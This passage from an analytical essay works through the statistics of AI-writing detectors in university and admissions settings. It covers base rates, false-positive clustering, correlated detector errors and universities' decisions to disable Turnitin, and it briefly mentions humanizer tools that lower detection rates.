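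In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, 68% had that label. Their suspicion therefore roughly doubled the odds that an essay was labelled as AI-written. At a base rate of 10%, the same increase in odds would raise the probability to about 19%, and at a base rate of 1%, to about 2%.

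A detector's flag adds its full weight to an existing suspicion only if the detector and the person who raised the suspicion can be wrong for different reasons. If an officer and a detector both react to formal, predictable prose, the flag adds little to what the officer has already noticed. The same applies to a second detector. Suppose two detectors each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.6%, and the base rate is 1%. If their errors are independent, a flag from both has a PPV of 99.6%. If they always make the same errors, the PPV is 60%, the same as for one detector. Visokay and colleagues declined to count the commercial Pangram 4 as a separate reading because its errors were too closely correlated with Open Pangram's.

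### Many essays by one student

If a detector has an FPR of 0.6% and its errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays during a degree has an 11% chance (1 − 0.994²⁰) of being wrongly flagged at least once. At a university with 10,000 students who all write their own essays, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,100 of them at some point.

False positives that cluster by writer would affect fewer students but harm each of them more. Suppose 5% of students write in a way that gives them an FPR of 12%, and nobody else is ever flagged. The average FPR is still 0.6%. The university would wrongly flag about 460 students instead of 1,100, but it would flag about 355 of them two or more times, compared with about 64 if errors were independent. A committee could easily take the second flag as confirmation of the first, when both come from the same writing style.

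The essays from before ChatGPT show how much false flags cluster by applicant in one real population. Each applicant wrote five essays, so the share with at least one false flag can be compared with the share expected if errors were independent.

| What counted as a flag, 2022 applicants | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
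| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.6% | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 2.8% | 11.9% | 13.2% |

The observed figures are only slightly lower than the expected ones, so false flags were mostly spread across different applicants, with a little clustering. That is reassuring for these detectors and this kind of essay, but the pattern may not hold for 20 essays in one discipline, where the writer has to follow the same conventions each time.

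### How universities have acted

Vanderbilt University was early to turn off Turnitin's AI detector. Its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) notes that the university submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a false positive rate of 1% could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. The university also objected that Turnitin had switched the feature on with less than 24 hours' notice and had not explained how it worked.

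Washington State University made a similar calculation when it cancelled its Turnitin contract in February 2026. The vice provost's memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), multiplied the 148,547 assessments that Turnitin analysed in autumn 2024 by a 1% false positive rate and got about 1,485 false flags. This is somewhat too high, because only human-written work can be falsely flagged. If 30% of the assessments had been machine-written, there would have been about 1,040 false flags. Neither university says how many papers Turnitin flagged, or would have flagged, in total, so their figures estimate the number of students at risk, but the PPV can't be calculated from them.

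Davis also reports that a third of the university's hearings on AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result, which the university does not accept as the sole evidence in a case. This shows how often instructors relied on the score alone, but not that a third of the accused were innocent.

The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites cost, bias against students whose first language is not English, and internal tests in which the product more than once labelled human text as 100% AI-generated. It also states that no product can effectively identify AI text, which is hard to reconcile with the low error rates commercial detectors have since achieved on plainly prompted text. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) announced that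 the university would disable the feature from January 2026 and presented the change as a matter of trust and clarity. The South African news site ITWeb reports that the universities of Cape Town, Stellenbosch and the Free State have also moved away from detectors over concerns about reliability.

Some universities keep the detector but limit how staff can use a flag. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* says staff may ask students for drafts and notes and discuss the work with them, but may not use the detector's result as the only evidence for an allegation. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* describes the tool's output as "information, not an indictment."

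The ruling on the Adelphi essay does not settle how much a flag is worth. Marber, the judge, could consider only whether the university had acted arbitrarily or broken its own rules. She annulled the finding and ordered the student's record expunged, but she did not assess Turnitin's accuracy. She quotes the university's code of conduct, which requires a "preponderance" of the relevant information, often read as a probability above 50%. By that standard, a single flag at a 1% base rate would be enough if the TPR were 90% (PPV 60%), but not if an unfamiliar generator cut the TPR to 50% (PPV 46%). Even in the first case, a university that acted on flags alone would punish four innocent students for every six guilty ones.

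### Detectors as a screen

A university can also use flags only to decide which students to talk to. With 10,000 essays, a 1% base rate and the error rates above, the detector flags 149 essays, 90 of them machine-written. A teacher can then ask each student why they chose an example, or have them defend the argument under a new assumption, as Schnell suggests. Suppose these conversations correctly confirm 80% of the machine-written essays and wrongly confirm 10% of the human-written ones. The university would act on 72 correct cases and about 6 false ones, a PPV of 92%. Without a detector, holding the same conversations about all 10,000 essays would produce 80 correct cases and 990 false ones.

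This improvement depends on the conversation providing evidence independent of the flag. A teacher who has seen "100%" may take a nervous answer as an admission, and a student who wrote the essay three weeks earlier may have forgotten some of it. Students also suffer before anyone clears them. Davis describes growing distress and anger among students over accusations based on false positives, and notes that they do not see Turnitin's report before their instructor does.

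People can still falsely suspect human writers when no detector is used. A third of the essays that admissions officers suspected of being AI-written in Isley and colleagues' study were human according to GPTZero. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and GPTZero's classification. An officer's private suspicion has no stated threshold, no measured FPR and no record that an applicant could challenge. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for responsible use and training instead of bans, and for rules agreed on by the whole institution instead of decisions by individual instructors.

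The strongest practical objection is that a screen may mostly catch careless users. "Humanizer" programs rewrite machine text to get past detectors. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram still detected text from one of them, StealthGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested newer versions of Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts that a model had rewritten and the humanizer Undetectable AI had then disguised. Detection fell below 4%. The researchers did not check whether the disguised abstracts kept their meaning, so some may have been useless to a student.

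If every student who used a chatbot disguised the text that well, a detector with an FPR of 0.6% would have a PPV of at most 43% at a 10% base rate, so most flagged students would be innocent. In reality, some students will always submit plain chatbot output, and they will account for most correct flags.

A detector that deters machine writing also lowers its own base rate. Suppose 30% of essays are machine-written when a university introduces a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.6%, which gives a PPV of 98.5%. If the fear of being caught cuts machine writing to 3%, the PPV falls to 82%, although the TPR and FPR haven't changed. The number of false flags rises slightly, because more students now write their own essays. A committee that learned to trust flags in the first year would be wrong about a larger share of them in the second, and would need to estimate the base rate again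 to notice.
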